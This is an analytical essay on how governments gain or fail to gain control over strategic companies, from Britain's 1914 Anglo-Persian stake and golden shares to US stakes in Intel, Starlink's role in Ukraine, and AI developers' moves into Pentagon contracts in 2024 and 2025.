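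The Admiralty had first planned only to sign a twenty-year fuel contract. But a contract of that size would make Anglo-Persian much more valuable, and Churchill asked why the state should not share in a gain it had created. According to The Spectator (1914), the government therefore bought £2 million of ordinary shares, £1,000 of preference shares and £199,000 of debentures (loans to the company). This gave it a narrow majority, which historians usually put at 51 percent. Most of the money went into developing the oilfield, and none was used to buy out existing shareholders.

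The government could appoint two directors with the power to veto any board decision. The Treasury appointed both, and one represented the Admiralty (Hansard (1922)). On May 20, 1914, the Treasury wrote to the company that it would use the veto only on matters of general policy. The letter, which Hansard (1929) prints in full, gives as examples foreign and military questions, a sale of the company, new drilling, and sales of oil to foreigners or on long contracts that might leave the navy short. The Treasury promised to interfere as little as possible in ordinary business, but it refused to make this promise binding. The other directors could appeal against a veto, though only to the Treasury and the Admiralty.

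The House of Commons approved the purchase by 254 votes to 18, according to the New Zealand Herald (1914). When the plan came back to the House in July, critics complained most about secrecy (Hansard). Churchill would not reveal the price in the fuel contract, or even what the navy had paid other suppliers, although Shell said it did not mind its own offer being published. Lord Charles Beresford, an admiral, called the purchase a "gambling transaction". Another member asked whether Britain now meant to defend the oilfield.

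The fuel contract covered less than half of the navy's needs, at prices that moved with the company's profits. Churchill argued that if the Admiralty paid too much, the Treasury would get the money back as a shareholder. But the Treasury would recover only part of any overpayment, because private investors owned nearly half of the company.

### The limits of the veto

In 1929 critics wanted the government to make Anglo-Persian lower its petrol prices. The government refused. It had checked the oil companies' figures and found that British prices were no higher than those abroad. It also cited its 1914 promise and published the Treasury's letter for the first time.

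The promise had more serious effects in Iran, as Persia was by then called. In late 1950 American companies agreed to split their profits equally with Saudi Arabia, and Iran wanted better terms from Anglo-Persian, which had become the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company. The company would not concede, and the British government, its majority owner, had no part in the negotiations, according to *Public Interest, Private Profits* (Petrini, 2014). Iran nationalized the company's business there in 1951. In April 1951, when the crisis had already begun, the Treasury renewed its promise of non-interference in a letter reprinted in Hansard (1977).

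The British government then had to defend a position it had not chosen. In 1953 Britain and the United States organized a coup that removed Iran's government, and the company returned with 40 percent of a new consortium. Petrini quotes the historian James Bamberg, who saw a contradiction in the British government giving up its say in the company's normal affairs when those affairs could closely concern it "with or without the shareholding".

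The veto was also the wrong tool because it could only stop the board from acting, and the trouble in Iran came from an offer the company did not make. Britain had met the same problem when telegraph companies would not build unprofitable lines. The shares also gave Britain power only over the company's board in London, while the oil was in Iran, which could seize it.

In October 1973 Arab producers cut their oil exports. The British government owned 48.2 percent of the company, by then called British Petroleum (BP), and still appointed two directors, according to Hansard's *Companies Government Participation*. On October 21 Prime Minister Edward Heath summoned the heads of BP and Shell to his country house and, in a conversation that Petrini's *Oil* (2016) calls stormy, told them not to cut supplies to Britain.

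Heath then reminded BP's chairman, Eric Drake, that the government owned half of the company, the journalist Anthony Sampson writes in *The Reckoning*. Drake, who had taken legal advice, replied that he would obey only a written order naming the countries that should go short instead of Britain. The companies feared that other countries would seize their assets if they favored Britain. Heath backed down. He could perhaps have signed the order, but the government would then have been openly taking oil from its allies.

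### Kuwait's stake in BP and the first golden shares

Margaret Thatcher's government sold nearly all of the state's remaining BP shares in October 1987, just as stock markets crashed. The Kuwait Investment Office, which invested for Kuwait's government, bought heavily and held about 22 percent of BP by May 1988 (MEES's *KIO Stake in BP Referred to UK Monopolies Commission* (1988)). In a January 1988 letter, Thatcher (1988) reported Kuwait's assurance that it did not want control of BP or a role in managing it.

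Despite this assurance, Britain's competition authority, the Monopolies and Mergers Commission, recommended on public interest grounds that Kuwait reduce its stake to 9.9 percent within about a year, and the government agreed. An official in the United Arab Emirates said the decision showed how vulnerable Arab investments were, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Gulf favoured to buy B.P*. The government later extended the deadline to three years. In January 1989, Kuwait promised not to buy more shares and to use no more than 9.9 percent of the votes in the meantime, according to the UK government's *The Government of Kuwait and The British Petroleum Company plc* (1989). Britain thus used competition law to limit a foreign state's power over BP after giving up almost all of its own shares.

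The government could have blocked the purchase sooner with a golden share. When a member of Parliament asked why it had not kept one, the Treasury minister Norman Lamont answered that BP had "always been in the private sector" (Hansard (1988)), but the state had owned about half of the company's shares for decades. The government did keep golden shares in several firms it privatized in the 1980s, including the oil company Britoil and the carmaker Jaguar.

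Ministers did not always use their golden shares. In 1988 the Treasury let BP buy Britoil in return for assurances, and in 1989 the government gave up its golden share in Jaguar so that Ford could buy the company. European law later made golden shares harder to keep. In 2003 the European Union's highest court ruled that Britain's golden share in the airport operator BAA illegally restricted the movement of capital.

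### Intel

On August 7, 2025, President Trump publicly demanded the resignation of Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan. Fifteen days later, Intel agreed to make the government one of its largest shareholders, and Tan kept his job.

The government paid for its Intel shares with money it had already promised. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) lists $5.7 billion in unpaid grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes chip factories, and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a program to make chips for the military. In return, Intel agreed to issue 433.3 million shares at an average price of $20.47, below the market price, for a stake that Intel (2025) put at 9.9 percent. More than a third of the shares went into escrow, to be released as the Secure Enclave money arrives.

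The Commerce Department, which holds the shares, has no seat on Intel's board and must generally vote as the board recommends. It may vote freely on a few matters, including any proposal that would seriously damage Intel's relationship with the US government.

The department also received five-year warrants to buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. It can use them only if Intel's stake in its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51 percent. If Intel sold the foundry when Intel's shares were worth $40, the government could pay $4.8 billion for shares worth $9.6 billion, at the other shareholders' expense. The warrants therefore discourage Intel from selling the foundry but do not forbid it.

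In September 2025 Intel registered the government's shares and warrants for possible resale, as the agreement required. The same month, the chip designer Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel at $23.28 a share. By the end of the year Intel's shares traded well above $30, which gave the government a large profit on paper. A one-year ban on transferring the shares ended in August 2026, but the government can sell them only through broad public offerings.

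The United States has less formal power over Intel than Britain had over Anglo-Persian. It has a smaller stake, no directors and no veto. Its influence over Intel comes from subsidies, tariffs and export controls, all of which it had before it owned any shares.

### US Steel and MP Materials

A government can get considerable power over a company without a financial stake, as the US government did with US Steel. In June 2025 the company gave the government a golden share to win approval for its purchase by Japan's Nippon Steel. The share lets the government veto plant closures and certain other decisions, according to *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026). That September, US Steel planned to stop processing steel at its works in Granite City, Illinois, but dropped the plan after the commerce secretary threatened a veto.

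The Defense Department's deal with MP Materials, which runs a rare-earth mine in California, is closer to the one with Anglo-Persian. In July 2025 the department agreed to buy $400 million of preferred stock, which together with warrants could give it about 15 percent of the company. It also guaranteed a minimum price for the company's main product for ten years and promised to take the output of a new magnet factory. Like the Admiralty in 1914, the department wanted a supply that a foreign power or a cartel could not cut off, and it became both a customer and a part-owner of the company. If the department pays above the market price, private shareholders receive part of the gain, as they would have at Anglo-Persian.

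The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, estimates that the Trump administration has stakes of various kinds in about twenty companies (cited in Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). In May 2026 the government added stakes in nine quantum computer developers, including IBM.

### Proposals for the AI developers

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, first suggested a government stake in AI companies to Trump in early 2025, according to *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* (Ma, 2026). In April 2026 Altman proposed a public wealth fund that would give Americans a share of the growth AI produces.

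On June 2 Senator Bernie Sanders announced a far more ambitious bill, the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. The largest AI companies would pay a one-time tax of 50 percent of their stock, in shares. A public fund would hold the shares, pay dividends to Americans and have votes and seats on the companies' boards. Sanders wants the government to be able to block company decisions that could harm the public.

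Three days later Trump said the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Ma quotes him as saying that the public would become "a partner with the companies" and would therefore like AI better. At that point the talks were about shares the companies would hand over voluntarily.

In early July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had suggested giving the US government a 5 percent stake in the company. Deutscher calculates that the stake would be worth $42.6 billion at OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion. According to Moon (2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*), Altman wanted the other leading AI companies to do the same. The plan may need an act of Congress.

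Anthropic's position is less clear. In June, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (Tech Times, 2026) reported that the company was "sitting it out", although Trump claimed to have spoken to all the companies. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may both want a government stake as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their difficulty making a profit.

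David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, opposed Sanders's bill, warning that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that had already begun. He argued that a government that owned and controlled AI could use it to watch citizens, rewrite history and reward approved behavior, and that the United States might beat China but end up with a similar system.

According to *'It would make 'em rich'* (Hale, 2026), Trump was still pursuing the idea on June 22. By early December 2026, no government stake in a frontier developer appears to have followed, and Sanders's bill had not become law.

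Sacks's objection applies much better to Sanders's bill than to OpenAI's offer. Ordinary shareholders cannot choose the board at OpenAI or Anthropic, so a 5 percent stake in either would bring the government little besides income, unless it also negotiated a golden share or a right to information. Even the income might be small, and Lichtenberg compares a stake in companies that lose so much money to a bailout.

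### The government as owner and regulator

A government that owns part of a company also makes and enforces the rules for it. The main worry is that the government will relax those rules to protect the value of its shares, or hold back the company's competitors.

The petrol dispute of 1929 is the closest historical test. The government investigated the prices of a company whose profits it shared and found nothing wrong. The comparison with foreign prices may well have been sound, but motorists had reason to distrust it. The promise of 1914 also made the government more reluctant to act. Without shares, it would have had no such promise to honour and could have considered price controls on their merits.

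The Iranian crisis suggests that owning shares in a company biases a government less than one might expect. By 1950 Britain collected more from Anglo-Iranian in taxes than Iran did in royalties, and British industry and the navy needed the oil. Britain would have had strong reasons to side with the company even without its shares. The United States owned no shares in the company and still joined the coup.

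The same is probably true of AI. The US government already wants American developers to stay ahead of China, and a small stake would add little to that motive. If OpenAI's value rose by a tenth, a 5 percent stake would gain about $4.3 billion, less than a quarter of what the federal government spends in a day. Dividends paid directly to households could matter more, because voters might then punish politicians for a safety rule that reduced their payments. Trump's hope that dividends would make people like AI more depends on the same effect.

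Favoritism between companies is a more serious risk. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on an Anthropic model, then lifted them on July 1. If the government had owned part of OpenAI and none of Anthropic, it would have stood to gain from restricting a rival's product, and Anthropic could have challenged its motives even if the security concern was real. Altman's proposal that every leading developer give the government the same percentage stake would mostly solve this problem for the companies included, but the government would still have a reason to protect them from newcomers.

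Foreign customers may also object. Intel earned 76 percent of its 2024 revenue outside the United States, and it warned investors that government ownership could bring new restrictions in other countries. Foreign users of American AI models already worry about US export controls, so a 5 percent stake would probably change little for them. Government ownership of half of the shares, along with seats on the board, would change more. Britain did not accept Kuwait's assurance that its 22 percent stake in BP was only an investment, and other governments would have even less reason to accept such an assurance about a 50 percent American stake.

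## Starlink in Ukraine

On February 26, 2022, two days after Russia invaded, Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked Elon Musk on Twitter for Starlink terminals. Musk replied within half a day that the service was active. Starlink, SpaceX's network of low-orbit satellites, carries internet traffic to and from small dishes on the ground. Ukraine's army soon depended on it, although no government had negotiated terms for its use in a war.

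### From donation to defense contract

Ukraine needed a new network quickly. About an hour before the invasion, Russian hackers had disabled thousands of modems on a satellite network that the American company Viasat owned and the Ukrainian military used. Starlink proved harder to disrupt, and soldiers could carry its dishes in a car.

The design also gives SpaceX a lot of control. Unlike a telegraph cable, Starlink can serve a country without a station there. SpaceX engineers in California can use software to change which parts of a battlefield in Ukraine have coverage, which terminals can connect and how fast a terminal can move before it loses its connection.

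By early April 2022, Ukraine had received 5,000 terminals through the US aid agency USAID. SpaceX had donated 3,667 of them, along with the internet service, and USAID had bought the rest. Ukraine had about 20,000 terminals that October and more than 50,000 by April 2025, according to its government. Poland bought many of them and paid about $50 million a year in subscriptions. Private donations also covered some of the cost, according to SBS's *'Ignorance and a big ego'* (2023).

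In September 2022 SpaceX told the Pentagon that it could not keep paying for Starlink service in Ukraine, which it expected to cost nearly $400 million over the next year. After CNN reported the letter in October, Musk said the company would keep providing the service for free. The Pentagon announced in June 2023 that it had a contract for Starlink in Ukraine, but did not disclose the terms. The Pentagon therefore had no such contract in September 2022, when Musk reportedly made his two most controversial decisions of the war.

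### The refusal near Crimea

That month Ukraine sent sea drones loaded with explosives toward the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. The drones lost their connection and washed ashore harmlessly, according to Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson, quoted in Fortune (2023). Isaacson's book originally said that Musk had secretly told engineers to turn off coverage within 100 kilometers of the Crimean coast to stop the attack.

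Musk denied this. According to Snopes (2023), he said that Starlink had never been active there and that he had refused a Ukrainian request to activate it "all the way to Sevastopol". Isaacson admitted that he had misunderstood when Musk made the decision, and The Washington Post added a correction to the extract it had published from the book. Mediaite's *Walter Isaacson Corrects Reporting on Elon Musk Cutting Ukrainian Military’s Access* reprints the correction.

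Musk and Isaacson now agree that there was no coverage when the attack began, that Ukraine asked for it, and that Musk refused. They still differ on the smaller question of why there was none. The Post's correction says Musk had "already disabled" coverage near Crimea, while Musk says SpaceX had never provided it.

Musk has given more than one reason for refusing. At first he said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war, a fear that DW's *Ukraine* (2023) also reports. According to SBS, CNN said the biography traced this fear to Musk's conversations with senior Russian officials. Musk later added that US sanctions covered Crimea, so SpaceX needed the government's permission to operate there, and that he would have obeyed an order from the president. Both reasons could be true, but the first was Musk's own judgment about the war, while the second was compliance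 with American law.

According to Isaacson, Musk told the US national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, and the top US general, Mark Milley, that he did not want Ukraine to use Starlink for attacks. There is no public evidence that either of them asked him to change his mind.

### The reported shutdown at Kherson

In July 2025 Reuters reported a more serious decision by Musk. In late September 2022, as Ukrainian troops tried to retake the Kherson region, he told a senior engineer to cut coverage in areas that included Kherson, according to three people familiar with the order (*Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service as Ukraine retook territory*, Deccan Herald, 2025). SpaceX staff then deactivated at least a hundred terminals. According to Brovko's summary for the Ukrainian site Babel, titled *Reuters*, drones and artillery units lost their connections, and a plan to encircle Russian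 troops at the town of Beryslav failed.

SpaceX told Reuters that the report was inaccurate but did not say which parts were wrong. Musk had written in March 2025 that SpaceX would never turn off Ukraine's terminals.

Ukrainian soldiers complained publicly of outages near the front in the autumn of 2022, but the cause is less well documented. Three anonymous sources told Reuters that Musk ordered coverage cut. Their account is credible, though no document has confirmed it. Some people thought at the time that SpaceX was blocking Russian-held areas to keep Russian troops off the network, and had not updated its map as the Ukrainians advanced. The shutdown probably did also affect some Russian-held areas, including part of the Donetsk region (RBC-Ukraine, citing Reuters), but an outdated map would not explain an order from Musk.

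If the account of the Kherson shutdown is accurate, the shutdown matters more than the refusal near Crimea, because SpaceX took away a service that troops were using in battle rather than declining to extend it to a new area. The shutdown may have let some Russian troops escape, but Ukraine still retook Beryslav and the city of Kherson in November.

### Blocking Russian terminals

*Elon Musk says Ukraine broke Starlink rules with drone strikes* (Silverman, 2026) quotes Starlink's terms of use, which describe the service as "not designed or intended" for use with offensive or defensive weapons. In February 2023, SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had taken steps to stop Ukraine from using Starlink to control drones. Ukrainian forces kept finding ways to control drones with it.

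Russian forces used Starlink too. SpaceX said in February 2024 that it did not sell or ship terminals to Russia, according to *Musk's SpaceX and Ukraine's defence ministry to block Russia's use of Starlink* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Russian buyers imported them through other countries and registered them under false owners. By the end of 2025, Russian troops were mounting the terminals on drones that could hit targets 80 kilometers behind the front. One Russian unit used such drones against vehicles on the highway that supplied Ukrainian forces in the western Donbas, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026).

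SpaceX and Ukraine's defense ministry responded together to Russian drones' use of Starlink in early 2026. SpaceX first made terminals in Ukraine disconnect when they moved too fast, which made them much less useful on drones. Ukraine then drew up a list of registered terminals, and SpaceX disconnected the rest (Brodkin, 2026, *Russian drones use Starlink*). On February 1, Musk posted that the measures seemed to have worked and offered to do more (quoted in TechSpot, 2026).

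No one disputes that SpaceX blocked Russian forces' Starlink terminals, but the evidence for the block's effect comes mostly from Ukraine. A source in Ukraine's General Staff said Russian attacks had decreased in some areas, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026). Russian military bloggers complained about the block, which makes the claim more believable (TWZ's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk's Starlink Restrictions* (2026)).

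Ukraine's drones also needed to move faster than the speed limit allowed, so SpaceX exempted them through special accounts on Starshield, its service for governments and armed forces. This arrangement created a new weakness for Ukraine, because anyone who could change the settings for those accounts could slow down its drones without affecting the rest of its communications.

### The speed limits of October and November 2026

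On October 14, 2026, Ukrainian drones using Starshield began losing their connections. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) reports cutoffs at speeds between 72 and 161 kilometers per hour before the limit settled at about 160. According to Cook's *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (2026), some of Ukraine's most-used drones could then fly only half as fast as before. These drones included interceptors that needed the speed to catch Russia's jet-powered attack drones.

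Two US officials and a Western official told Reuters that the order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside the White House and reached the Pentagon, SpaceX's largest Starshield customer, as a message that the service needed to be slowed. A senior Ukrainian official said American officials had told Kyiv the same thing. According to the report, carried by The Straits Times as *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026), President Trump wanted Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries and blamed those attacks for high energy prices before the November midterm elections.

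The limit could not have stopped those attacks directly. Kirill Lyukov, who works on drones for a Ukrainian charity, pointed out to Militarnyi that Ukraine has never been able to use Starlink over Russian territory, where the refineries are. He thought the limit might be meant to pressure Ukraine, but did not rule out a software fault.

Musk wrote that the US government owned and controlled Starshield, and that the military and ultimately the president decided any limits. Secretary of State Marco Rubio denied that anyone in the White House had given such an order. Trump said, "It wasn't me, and I don't think it was Elon." *Elon Musk's SpaceX faces funding threat over Ukraine satellite dispute* (Mollman, 2026) includes these statements and cites a CNN report that SpaceX executives and defense officials had privately told some lawmakers that the decision came from the White House.

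Musk's description of Starshield omits that the service uses Starlink's commercial satellites as its backbone, although the US government has bought some Starshield satellites of its own. SpaceX staff therefore probably had to make the change, no matter who ordered it.

SpaceX restored the service on October 24. The same day, Musk acknowledged a separate restriction on civilian Starlink. He said that Ukraine had broken Starlink's terms by using it for offensive drone strikes and that SpaceX had closed the "loophole". Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to President Zelensky, replied that this was impossible because civilian terminals in Ukraine already disconnected at 70 to 90 kilometers per hour and did not work in Russia, according to ABC News' *Ukraine disputes Musk's claim that its military violated Starlink's terms of service* (2026).

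In November Zelensky said that the 161-kilometer limit was back along the whole front and in occupied territory, and that Russian drones were getting through as a result (Meduza's *Zelensky says Starshield again being restricted at the front* (2026)). SpaceX denied making any changes. On November 24 Zelensky said the limits were still in place (NV's *SpaceX still restricting Starshield for Ukrainian forces, undermining air defense* (2026)).

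Nine senators from both parties asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate whether US officials had approved the October limits or known about them in advance (Anadolu's *US senators seek Pentagon watchdog probe into reported Starshield disruptions in Ukraine* (2026)). The inspector general declined, calling the issue a contractual matter for the Air Force and Space Force (ABC News' *Pentagon inspector general declines to investigate Starlink disruptions in Ukraine* (2026)). Representative Jim Himes, who is due to chair the House Intelligence Committee from January, then warned Musk that Congress could restrict funding for SpaceX's systems. Himes suspected that SpaceX might have changed a government service on its own.

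### What the US government could have done

In 2022 the US government could have signed a contract specifying where Starlink had to work. It could also have licensed service in Crimea under its own sanctions and told Musk that it wanted the attack to go ahead. It probably did not want the attack, because the Biden administration was itself worried about escalation and was refusing to send Ukraine long-range missiles.

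The US government also had ways to compel SpaceX. The Defense Production Act lets the president make companies put defense orders first. The Communications Act of 1934 goes further, letting the president take control of radio stations in a war or national emergency if the government compensates the owners. This power resembles the clause that let British ministers take over cable stations. No president has used this power on a satellite network that serves a foreign army.

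Threatening SpaceX is more difficult. The company needs federal licenses and contracts, but the government needs its rockets and satellites just as much, so cutting its funding would also hurt the armed forces. Himes may not have enough votes for a cut anyway.

### Independent power, supplier or instrument

Bremmer and others cite Starlink as proof that companies now act like states. The best support for this claim is the Ukrainian offensive in Kherson, which the United States was arming and which Musk, if Reuters is right, disrupted on his own judgment by cutting Starlink service. But this does not show that SpaceX could have defied the US government, which is not known to have ordered it to restore the service. Musk's refusal to provide service in Crimea was consistent with US sanctions and with the US government's caution.

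SpaceX acted more like an ordinary supplier when it blocked Russian terminals, because it was enforcing its own sales policy at a customer's request. Its ban on weapons use is also a supplier's rule, like those AI developers set for their models, but SpaceX enforced it unevenly. Ukraine used Starlink to fly armed drones for years, and Musk objected most loudly when he was being criticized.

By October 2026, SpaceX was probably acting as an instrument of the US government. The evidence for a White House order is stronger than the evidence against one, since several officials independently described an order and the denials mostly concerned Trump himself. Rubio's denial was broader, but he also said the slowdown "sort of happened". The origin of the November limits is much less clear.

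The change weakened Ukraine's position. In 2022, Ukraine could at least appeal to Washington when Musk refused a request. Four years later, Musk referred Ukraine to the U.S. president, who said it was not his decision, and Ukraine could not tell whom it had to persuade.

### The search for substitutes

Ukraine has no full replacement for Starlink. Its forces can guide some drones by radio or through a fiber-optic cable that unrolls behind them, and one drone battalion told Militarnyi that it had always expected this day to come. But radio is easier to jam than Starlink, and a cable limits how far a drone can fly. Ukraine could have spread its communications over more networks earlier, though none offered the same speed at a similar price.

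Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, said in March 2025 that his country would look for other suppliers if SpaceX proved unreliable. Musk told him to be quiet and said there was "no substitute for Starlink".

Russia had to find an alternative to Starlink after SpaceX blocked its terminals. By November 2026 it was using its new Rassvet satellites for military communications over Ukraine, according to Ukrainian intelligence (Flynn, 2026, *Russia using own version of Starlink for military comms over Ukraine*).

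The closest European alternative is OneWeb, which has about 650 satellites, compared with Starlink's many thousands. Britain helped rescue it from bankruptcy in 2020 and kept a golden share when the French company Eutelsat bought it. France has since become Eutelsat's largest shareholder. Germany has paid for OneWeb service in Ukraine, but Ukraine had fewer than a thousand OneWeb terminals in April 2025, and they cost far more than Starlink's.

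The European Union is planning its own network, IRIS², with about 290 satellites. The European Commission proposed it nine days before the invasion, but did not sign the main contract until December 2024 and expects full service around 2030. Meanwhile, Germany is reportedly paying for Ukraine's Starshield service under a contract that runs until April 2027, though this did not prevent the speed limits.

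## How AI developers became defense suppliers in 2024 and 2025

The main AI developers took up defense work later and with more hesitation than SpaceX, which was launching satellites for the US military long before Ukraine asked for Starlink. At the start of 2024, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all had published rules against some or all military uses of their technology. By mid-July 2025, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and Meta had opened its models to the US armed forces and their contractors.

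### Google's withdrawal from Project Maven

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in drone video. The military had about 1,100 drones and wanted to use their footage to target air strikes against the Islamic State. Google won a contract that September but worked through a Virginia company, ECS Federal, which hid its role until journalists revealed it in March 2018. About 4,000 employees signed a letter arguing that "Google should not be in the business of war", and a dozen resigned, according to *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018).

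On June 1 the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract. Executives had downplayed the contract, saying it was worth $9 million, but The Intercept (2018) found that the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year. Even that was only about 0.2 percent of Google's revenue at the time, so the company gave up little money to keep its engineers.

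In the AI principles it published six days later, Google promised not to develop weapons, or surveillance tools that violated international norms. It said it would still work with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' health care, and search and rescue. The principles did not clearly prohibit or allow analyzing drone video, and Google did not promise to turn down similar work in future.

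### How the rules changed

OpenAI loosened its rules first. Until January 10, 2024, its usage policy banned both weapons development and "military and warfare" uses. The company then removed the military ban without announcing the change, but kept a ban on developing or using weapons. *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024), published by The Intercept, reported the change. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools for the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and that the new wording gave it the clarity to discuss such work. He would not say whether the policy's rule against harming others covered all military use.

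Critics found the distinction between weapons and other military work unconvincing. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman told The Intercept that a weapon is part of a larger system that includes command and control, so a company that helped run the system could not honestly deny involvement in the weapon's use. Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in the safety of autonomous systems, objected that the old policy had ruled out military work altogether, while the new one stressed flexibility and compliance with the law, which often permits developing weapons.

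**Anthropic** kept its general policy but made exceptions for selected government agencies. From June 2024 it allowed some of them to use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis, including early warning of military activity. That November it joined the data company Palantir and Amazon's cloud business to offer Claude to US defense and intelligence agencies. Claude ran on a Palantir system accredited at Impact Level 6, which the Pentagon requires for secret data (Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024)).

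Anthropic's rules are harder for outsiders to check because its public policy lets it agree to different limits with a government customer if, "in Anthropic's judgment", the safeguards are adequate. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* points out that the company has no public procedure for disclosing the exceptions it grants.

Anyone can download Meta's Llama models, but their license forbade military and espionage uses. On November 4, 2024, three days before the Palantir announcement, Meta exempted US agencies and their contractors from this ban, and extended the offer to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) describes uses such as Oracle's summaries of aircraft maintenance documents and Scale AI's work on planning operations and finding adversaries' vulnerabilities.

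Days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted an older Llama model for military use. Meta called this unauthorized but could not take the model back. Meta's license therefore mattered mostly to American contractors, which had legal and reputational reasons to follow it.

On December 4, 2024, OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, a weapons maker, to improve systems that defend troops against drones. The companies planned to train OpenAI's models on Anduril's data so that the systems could "detect, assess and respond to" threats in real time. OpenAI still banned the use of its technology for weapons, and presumably thought that helping to stop drones did not violate that ban.

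Some OpenAI employees doubted that the work would stay defensive. The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism* reports that they asked on internal forums how OpenAI would keep the technology from being used against other targets, such as crewed aircraft. They had some reason to ask, because the companies' press release, reprinted in Soldier Systems' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance U.S. Artificial Intelligence Leadership*, listed "legacy manned platforms" among the threats. OpenAI's leaders defended the deal. In the release, Sam Altman said it would protect American military personnel and help the national security community use AI responsibly.

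In May 2024, nearly 200 employees of **Google** DeepMind, the company's AI division, signed a letter asking Google to drop its military customers. They argued that selling DeepMind's technology to armies at war broke Google's 2018 principles, TIME reported. In February 2025, Google removed the pledges on weapons and surveillance from those principles.

The table compares each company's rules before and after these changes.

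| Company | Before | After | Still forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No military use or weapons development | No general ban on military use (January 2024) | Developing or using weapons, injuring people, destroying property, breaking into computer systems |
| Anthropic | The same limits for all users | Exceptions for selected agencies (June 2024) | Designing or using weapons, disinformation, censorship, malicious cyber operations |
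| Meta | No military, warfare, nuclear or espionage use | Exception for the US and four allied governments and their contractors (November 2024) | The same uses, for everyone else |
| Google | No weapons, and no surveillance that violates international norms | Both pledges removed (February 2025) | No specific military use, though work must respect international law and human rights |

Google went furthest, because it was the only one of the four to drop an explicit promise about weapons. Google's *Responsible AI*, the post that announced the change, said the company would still weigh whether each project's benefits substantially outweighed its risks. That leaves the decision to Google's managers, and employees can no longer point to a rule that a weapons contract would break. xAI, which Musk founded in 2023, had no comparable pledge to withdraw.

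### The Pentagon contracts

OpenAI announced a contract with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million on June 16, 2025. On July 14 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced contracts with the same ceiling for Anthropic, Google and xAI. The office wanted the companies to develop "agentic" systems, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, for use in warfare, intelligence and administration (CDAO 2025).

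OpenAI and the Pentagon described their contract differently. OpenAI (2025) emphasized health care for service members, purchasing data and cyber defense. The Pentagon said in its notice that the prototypes would address problems in "both warfighting and enterprise domains". An OpenAI official told Breaking Defense that the company's rules still prohibited using its technology to develop or use weapons (*‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO*, 2025).

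The $200 million was an upper limit, and the Pentagon committed only $1,999,998 to OpenAI at the start. By the end of March 2026, it had extended the contract by a year and raised its recorded potential value by one dollar, according to the contract database HigherGov. The government may have paid OpenAI more through other agreements, which would not appear in this record.

### Why the companies changed course

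Revenue is a weak explanation for why the developers took these contracts. Breaking Defense calculated that the full $200 million would equal 2 percent of the $10 billion a year OpenAI was then earning. Anthropic's two-year agreement would have brought in at most an average of $25 million a quarter, less than 2 percent of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2025. For Google, $200 million was less than 0.1 percent of annual revenue. Only xAI was small enough for the full amount to matter much.

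A more plausible motive is the hope of larger contracts later. Google had expected Maven to grow from $9 million to $250 million a year, and OpenAI used its Pentagon award to launch a program for selling to government at every level. Revenue explains Meta's decision less well, because Meta gave Llama away.

The reason the companies gave most often was competition with China or authoritarian states in general. Clegg argued that the world would settle on some open AI standard whether or not the United States took part, and that an American one would be better than a Chinese one. OpenAI and Anduril warned that the United States could lose the technological edge its security depends on. Anthropic said democracies had to keep their lead to protect against authoritarian misuse of AI, and Google wrote of a "global competition" for AI leadership.

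These statements may have been sincere, but they also made a commercial decision sound patriotic. The rivalry was not new. When Google left Maven in 2018, a Pentagon advisory board was already comparing AI's importance to that of nuclear weapons in the 1940s.

By 2024 the technology had become far more useful. A Pentagon task force spent almost 18 months studying generative AI, which produces text, images and code, and cautiously approved it in December 2024. Some of the armed forces remained wary, and the Marine Corps had told its staff that fall to "distrust and verify all outputs". But a model that could summarize thousands of documents was obviously valuable to the Pentagon, and a developer that refused to sell it was withholding something more important than help with drone video.

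Companies may also have wanted to influence policy, and the evidence for this is strongest for Meta. In late 2024 American officials were debating whether to restrict open models, and Fortune (2024) described Meta's offer of Llama to the military as part of its fight to keep them open. Congress would find it harder to restrict Llama if Lockheed Martin and the intelligence agencies were using it.

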